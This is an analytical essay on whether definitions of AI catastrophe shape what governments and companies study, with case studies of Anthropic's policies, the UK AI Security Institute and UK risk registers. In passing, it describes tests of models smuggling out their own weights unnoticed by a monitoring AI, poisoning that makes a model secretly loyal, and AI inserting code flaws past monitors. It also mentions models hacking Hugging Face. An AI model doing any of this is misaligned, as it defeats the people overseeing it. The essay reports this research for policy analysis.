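In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned about AI that would amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Quartz sorts the essay's risks into five groups: AI acting on its own, misuse by individuals, misuse by states, economic disruption, and indirect effects on culture and society. Amodei treats the use of AI to seize power as a main danger and includes AI companies among those who might do it. He wrote that they could "brainwash their massive consumer user base" (quoted in Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei later said on a podcast that power had concentrated in the industry "almost overnight, almost by accident".

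The laws that Amodei proposes are narrower than these warnings. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) calls for mandatory outside testing for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and would let the government block a model only because of these four risks. Anthropic (2026) released a similar legislative framework. Kyrylenko (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Defines Catastrophe as More Than 50 Casualties*, reported for the conservative magazine The New American that the company's bill set thresholds of more than 50 casualties and $1 billion in damage. If so, Anthropic has proposed putting into law almost the same figures that it leaves out of its own policy.

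There are good reasons for a narrow law. Amodei wants simple rules that impose the least burden necessary, with protection against political favouritism. A president who could block any model that "concentrated power" might use that authority against companies that supported the opposition.

Amodei therefore proposes other measures against seizures of power. Courts and legislatures should oversee autonomous weapons, and governments should not use fully autonomous ones within their own countries. Anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the state should have access to AI at least as capable as the state's. Amodei also thinks AI companies need more separation of power than ordinary firms. These proposals fit the danger better than testing a model would, but they were only ideas to consider, while Anthropic had drafted detailed legislation for the four tested risks.

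*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside companies, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. Its examples of misuse and failure are cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. If the assessments follow the June proposal, they will not cover seizure of power, but some of the other elements would still make a seizure harder. A plotter would also have to get past the evaluators, who would have nearly the same access as employees, and a limit on self-improvement would make it harder for one company to pull far ahead in secret.

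### One company's documents and the four scenarios

Anthropic is a good test case because its documents cover more of the four scenarios than the safety frameworks alone.

| Scenario | *Responsible Scaling Policy* | Constitution | Amodei's June proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover with survivors | Yes, as misaligned AI | Forbidden | Compulsory testing |
| Slow displacement | No threshold | Only the effects on how people think | Help for workers |
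| Seizure by a few | Partly, through automated research and controls on insiders | Forbidden | Separate limits on states and companies |
| Lasting suffering | Only if another listed risk causes it | No absolute rule against it as such | Only if another listed risk causes it |

Anthropic's safety framework and model rules cover an AI takeover at every stage. The company examines whether its models could carry out sabotage that would make a later global catastrophe much more likely, so it can assess the risk before any deaths or property losses occur. It also trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

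No threshold or absolute rule specifically covers lasting suffering, although Claude's general ethical training should make it refuse to help with torture. The constitution takes seriously the possibility that Claude itself can be harmed, which few policy documents do for any digital mind, but this concern does not amount to a plan for a future with trillions of digital minds.

The constitution forbids Claude to help with a seizure of power, and the search for unauthorised training would protect that rule from tampering. But the company's leaders control both the rule and the search, and only outside evaluators or a law could stop them from changing both at once.

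Slow displacement is the largest gap. Amodei proposes wage insurance, tax incentives for keeping staff and, if jobs disappear for good, a basic income that taxes on relevant companies could help fund. He thinks people also need purpose and agency, which he considers more important than money but which he says policy can't directly provide. These measures could keep people out of poverty, but they could also produce the kind of state that Kulveit and colleagues worry about, which is funded by taxes on AI companies and no longer needs its citizens to work.

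## Whether definitions change what institutions do

The definition of AI catastrophe is worth arguing about only if its wording affects which risks people manage. Adding seizures of power to it would achieve little if institutions already study them, and nothing if institutions would ignore them whatever the definition.

### Two explanations

Suppose a government sets up an agency to prevent AI catastrophes and defines a catastrophe as an event that kills many people. The staff decide how much help with a biological weapon is too much, write tests for it, and hire biologists to run them. Ministers read the biologists' reports before setting the next budget, and they give the biologists more money because nobody has created a team to study other kinds of catastrophe. After five years the agency knows a great deal about pathogens but hasn't studied how much the treasury still depends on taxing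 workers.

The rival explanation is that the agency's staffing shapes its definition of catastrophe. The agency begins with biologists and computer-security experts because the government already employs them, and officials then define catastrophe to fit what these people can test. Stix and colleagues did something similar when they left disempowerment out of a method that needed prices. If this explanation is right, adding "concentration of power" to the definition would add a paragraph to the annual report but change little else.

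Both explanations can be partly true, since biologists hired under one definition will probably help write the next. But the explanations imply different results when the wording changes.

| | If wording drives the work | If wording follows the work |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | The work changes after the wording | The work changes first |
| A topic leaves the definition | Staff stop working on it | Staff continue if they can and want to |
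| A topic enters the definition | Staff start something they had not planned | Staff were already working on it |

The most convincing test would compare institutions whose wording changed with similar ones whose wording did not. The EU code offers a chance to do this, because it made concentration of power an example of a risk in July 2025, and some companies signed it while Meta refused. Let $S_0$ and $S_1$ be the average number of tests for helping with a seizure of power that signatories run on each model before and after that date, and $N_0$ and $N_1$ the same for companies that did not sign. The code's effect is then roughly

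$$(S_1 - S_0) - (N_1 - N_0)$$

If signatories went from no tests to four while other companies went from none to one, we would attribute three of the signatories' tests to the code. Even this could mislead, because companies that already cared about the risk may have been more likely to sign. Companies also don't publish enough about their tests for anyone to make this comparison.

Cases suggest that wording matters most when a legal duty depends on it. California's officials did not think OpenAI had to report its models' hack of Hugging Face, because the hack fell outside the statute's definition. OpenAI also put manipulation back on a list of risks in a document it wrote to comply with the law, a year after dropping persuasion from its own framework. An agency's name and mission are much less binding, and Britain has changed both.

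### The British institute's change of name

When the UK government launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the stated goal was to "explore all the risks", including social harms, according to eWeek. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks "with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would get a new team on criminal misuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle (2025) gave the same reason for the name in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science and technology committee.

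People disagreed about how much had changed. eWeek called the change a significant departure from the original mandate. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, the AI Now Institute interpreted a new partnership with defence scientists as a turn towards military and national security uses of AI. But Kyle said in the press release that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start.

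The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, which the trade association techUK (2025) described that May, gives a better idea of what staff went on to do.

| Topic | February 2025 announcement | Later work |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and freedom of speech | Excluded | Not among the six research areas |
| Criminal misuse | Added | One of the six |
| Loss of control | Not mentioned | One of the six, as "autonomous systems" |
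| Dependence on AI, changes in the labour market | Not mentioned | Part of a new research area for 2025 |
| Manipulation by AI | Not mentioned | One of the six, as "human influence" |
| Concentration of power | Not mentioned | Not among the six |

The announcement did not mention loss of control, but the institute continued to work on it. Ten days later Kyle told Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves" and that the institute would be critical to dealing with them, in a statement republished by Parallel Parliament (2025). Researchers at the institute built 50 tasks to measure whether a model could copy itself across the internet. One task is to smuggle out a model's weights while doing a legitimate job, without another AI system noticing. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says success rates on its self-replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between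 2023 and 2025, so this work began under the old name and continued under the new one.

The grants fit both the old name and the new one. techUK reported that a fund launched in March 2025 specifically supported research into preventing misuse, which fits the new name. But in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, technology minister Narayan (2026) said that the institute was also supporting a consortium with up to £27 million for alignment research, which fits the old name better.

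The institute started its work closest to slow displacement after it narrowed its name. Under the heading "societal resilience", it planned to use data, interviews and field observation to track how businesses and individuals use AI. Its list of possible large-scale risks includes widespread overreliance on AI and threats to economic stability from changes in the labour market. The list does not include citizens losing political influence, but ten years of tracking dependence on AI would produce much of the evidence that Kulveit and colleagues want.

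The study of human influence is mostly about individuals. In one experiment, people and chatbots play a game in which a detective has to use a conversation to work out the gender of another player, who may be lying. In June 2026 the AI Security Institute published a test of whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked.

This is evidence against a simple version of the claim that wording determines what an institution works on. "Security" is narrower than "safety", yet staff kept studying loss of control and began studying dependence. The exclusion of bias fits the claim better, because the government ruled the subject out by name and the agenda has no research area for it. But ministers presumably decided to drop the subject before they announced it, in which case the wording didn't cause the exclusion. Internal records could show whether research on bias was winding down before February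 2025.

The wording doesn't explain why concentration of power is absent. The institute says it prioritises risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, that advanced AI makes much worse, and that a government research body is well placed to address. A seizure of power easily meets the first two conditions. The third is harder to meet, because the institute reports to ministers and security officials, who are among the people who could carry out a seizure. The institute also keeps part of its work secret, so it may be studying the subject without saying so.

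### Separate lists for sudden and slow risks

The UK government lists sudden and slow dangers in different documents. The sudden ones go in the *National Risk Register*, the public version of a classified assessment, which includes only risks that could have a substantial national impact on safety, security or critical systems. The slow ones go in the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, first published in July 2025. Officials chose its entries by consulting experts inside and outside government.

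| | National Risk Register, 2026 | Chronic Risks Analysis, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What belongs in it | Events with a beginning and an end that need an emergency response | Long-term challenges that erode the economy, security or way of life |
| Size | 87 risks and 8 linked scenarios | 26 risks |
| Method | A reasonable worst case, scored from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact | Evidence reviews, workshops on possible futures, and maps of how risks interact |
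| Place of AI | Mainly something that worsens other risks, such as cyberattacks | An entry of its own |

The UK's National Risk Register counts more than deaths and damage when it scores a risk's impact. According to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the score covers seven kinds of consequence, including effects on people's behaviour, security and the international order. A score of 5 means "catastrophic", but the guide's examples of catastrophic impact are large numbers of casualties and high economic costs.

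AI first appeared in the register in 2023, when officials described its risks as "spanning chronic and acute", according to Tech Monitor. They now classify AI as a chronic risk. An AI takeover that happened over a weekend would be as sudden as any event in the register, so "chronic" is an odd label for it. If this is a mistake, it comes from classifying the technology instead of the outcome.

In February 2026 someone in Parliament asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Jarvis (2026), a Cabinet Office minister, replied in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, that AI was already in the register as a chronic risk and that the technology department's own AI risk register included loss of control. The guide to the next edition, published in July, does not mention loss of control among the additions.

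This classification may well affect preparation. When Parliament asked how preparation for loss of control was coordinated across government, Narayan described research and grants but no emergency plan. For attacks by hostile states, which are in the register, the government has announced a multi-day rehearsal in 2027 involving ministers and hundreds of officials (Defence Online, 2026). The government may also have secret plans for loss of control.

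The register's time limits also make permanent losses look smaller. Officials estimate the chance of an accident over five years and of a deliberate attack over two. If an outcome has the same probability $p$ every year, its probability over $n$ years is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p$ at 0.1%, this comes to about 0.5% over five years, which scores 2 out of 5 for likelihood, and nearly 5% over 50 years. The short period does little harm for a flood, because the country recovers and officials can make a new estimate for the next five years. After a permanent seizure of power, officials could not correct the score in a later edition.

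The *Chronic Risks Analysis* contains parts of the argument about slow displacement. In its entry on AI, it warns that automation could reduce income tax revenue because fewer people would have jobs. In a separate entry on large technology companies, it warns that a few of them could threaten to leave the country unless they got low taxes and light regulation, "potentially weakening governmental control". Kulveit and colleagues' worry about the state combines these two points. The analysis links the two entries by noting that AI increases these companies' power, but it treats the lost tax revenue as an economic problem, and its examples of measures against AI risk do not address that loss.

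Officials responsible for a sudden risk must show how risks on the chronic list, including AI, make it worse. This is useful if AI helps criminals attack a water company. But it covers a slow change only if that change leads to an emergency, and slow displacement might never do so.

The register can change to include threats to political life. Its 2026 edition added interference in British democracy, but Defence Online reported that this followed new measures, announced a week earlier, to check company donations and cap donations from overseas. The same edition removed disruption to Russian gas supplies because Britain had already reduced its dependence on them. The one-week gap proves little about which came first, because officials had probably prepared the donation rules and the register together, but both changes seem to reflect what the government was already doing more than they influenced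 it.

### What hundreds of documents cover

A larger sample can show whether the British and Californian texts are unusual. The MIT AI Risk Initiative has classified more than 1,000 laws, standards and other documents in AGORA, an archive of AI policy kept by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to score each document on 24 kinds of risk. A score of 1 means the document does not mention the risk, 2 means it mentions the risk briefly, and 3 means it sets out measures in some detail. Power centralisation was among the five risks that the initiative found in the fewest documents.

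*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examines the 684 US federal government documents whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. The documents include proposals as well as enacted laws.

| Risk | Documents mentioning it | Share of all 684 | Documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in AI systems | 332 | 48.5% | 73 |
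| Dangerous capabilities, such as developing weapons | 123 | 18.0% | 40 |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 64 | 9.4% | 16 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 5.6% | 10 |
| Power centralisation and unfair distribution of benefits | 21 | 3.1% | 1 |
| Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort | 16 | 2.3% | 0 |
| AI welfare and rights | 0 | 0% | 0 |

Only one document in the collection had detailed measures on power centralisation. That category also includes unfair sharing of AI's benefits, so some of the 21 documents may be about ordinary inequality rather than a seizure of power. No document mentioned the welfare of AI systems, which would matter a great deal if future digital minds could suffer.

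However, more documents mention the loss of human agency than mention AI pursuing its own goals, so the figures don't show that lawmakers pay more attention to loss of control than to every kind of disempowerment. Part of the reason may be that the agency category includes people handing individual decisions to AI or feeling disempowered, which is much milder than a whole society losing its influence. Most of the documents deal with neither rogue AI nor disempowerment.

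The counts are rough. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* says that researchers chose the language model after comparing five models with six human reviewers on six documents. The model tends to report a risk where a document only uses governance language, so even the low figures may be too high. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, an earlier analysis, warned that the model handled the "governance failure" category too poorly for its high ranking to be meaningful. Hung and colleagues also give a minor bill the same weight as a major executive order.

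Researchers' lists of risks have gaps too. When MIT launched its database of AI risks in 2024, the frameworks in it covered, on average, only 34% of the 23 kinds of risk it then used, according to ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks*. The most complete framework covered 70%. A legislator who copied an expert's list would therefore probably have left something out.

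A count at one point in time can't show whether omitting a risk made agencies neglect it. But the pattern gives some support to a rival explanation, that lawmakers may write most about what they already know how to regulate. Hung and colleagues found that risks which fit established kinds of regulation, such as privacy and computer security, were more likely to get detailed treatment. Government administration and national security, which the state runs itself, were also the only two sectors that got detailed treatment in most of the documents mentioning them. If so, a new definition of power concentration would achieve more with a test that an agency could run.

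### Whether other laws are enough

Defenders of narrow AI definitions can point out that other laws already limit power. AGORA mostly leaves out general laws that apply to AI without being about it, so its 3.1% figure for power centralisation doesn't measure how much law there is on power. Competition law limits monopolies, election law limits the influence of money and foreign states, and constitutional law limits what a government can do. A 2024 act gave Britain's competition authority new powers over the largest digital companies, and the authority has investigated cloud computing, where two companies controlled 70–90% of the market in 2023. These laws come with real penalties and experienced enforcement staff, which a new clause on "disempowerment" would lack.

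This argument is strong for concentrated markets but weaker for concentrated power. Competition authorities investigate whether companies treat customers and rivals fairly. They would have no obvious reason to investigate a company with many competitors, even if its chief executive had built a secret loyalty into a military AI model. If several large companies threatened to leave unless the government relaxed its rules, those rules might include competition law.

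Election law has a similar limit, because in slow displacement votes can be counted honestly and still decide very little. Constitutional law is more relevant, but judges rely on police officers and civil servants to carry out their decisions. A leader who has replaced these people with obedient AI can ignore a court more safely. In Britain, an ordinary majority in Parliament can also change most constitutional rules.

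Hung and colleagues doubt that legislators would fill such gaps quickly enough if they waited until the gaps became obvious. They note that some of the AI documents in their sample took more than a year to go from proposal to enactment, and one took 664 days. That one concerned a fellowship programme for flood research, so it is weak evidence of how fast a frightened legislature could act. Speed is a bigger problem if the people seizing power control the legislature.

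### Whether protection against rogue AI also covers the rest

A government may not need a separate programme on people using AI to seize power if its work on rogue AI also protects against them. The British institute's research gives this argument some support. Its staff study "model poisoning", in which an attacker tampers with a model's weights to control an otherwise harmless AI. A coup leader could use this method to make a model secretly loyal to them. The institute also plans to test whether AI systems can insert security flaws into a developer's code without the people monitoring them noticing, and better monitoring would make it harder for human plotters to do the same.

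But the agenda describes poisoning as an attack by third parties. The institute also works as a technical partner to AI developers, telling them about weaknesses so that they can fix them. That arrangement is right when the attacker is an outsider, but a chief executive who was poisoning the company's own model would learn from it which methods the government can detect. The institute could partly solve this by applying the same detection methods to a copy of the finished model and reporting the results to the buyer and an independent auditor as well as to the company.

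Alignment research helps less when people misuse AI that obeys them. Narayan said that the £27 million would support ways of making AI systems "operate according to our goals", but this would not stop a minister from using such a system to help cancel an election. An official who classes both rogue AI and the misuse of obedient AI as "AI safety" might still record both as dealt with.

Research on dependence applies better to other kinds of catastrophe. If an office can still function when its AI fails, its staff also keep some ability to refuse an order. The institute's new research on overreliance could therefore help against gradual displacement and seizures of power as well as accidents, although nobody designed it for the first two.

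### Whether a broad mandate would dilute the work

An institute that had to study every harm from AI might study none of them well. The UK government defended its narrower focus on these grounds, saying it would help build scientific evidence on the most serious risks. Specialists are scarce, and a team that moves between bioweapons, biased hiring software and the future of democracy may never become expert in any of them.

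The more people a new subject needs, the more it takes away from an institute's existing work. Suppose an institute has six teams of ten researchers. Moving three people to a new team on power concentration would take 5% of the staff, which is a small loss if three people can do useful work on a danger that nobody else in government studies. If a useful team needs twenty people, it would take a third of the staff, and the objection is much stronger. Checking models for hidden loyalties could begin with a few people because it uses skills the institute already has. Measuring a whole country's loss of influence would need economists and political scientists with years of data, so a statistics office would be better placed to do it.

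Dividing the work also avoids dilution, provided someone covers the remaining subjects. In Britain, the technology department's AI risk register is supposed to cover the full range, according to Jarvis. But a risk can be on the register without anyone testing for it. For each risk, ministers could publish which body is responsible, how many people work on it and what they have measured. Some of the people working on the risk of a seizure of power should report to Parliament rather than to ministers, since the government itself might be the danger.
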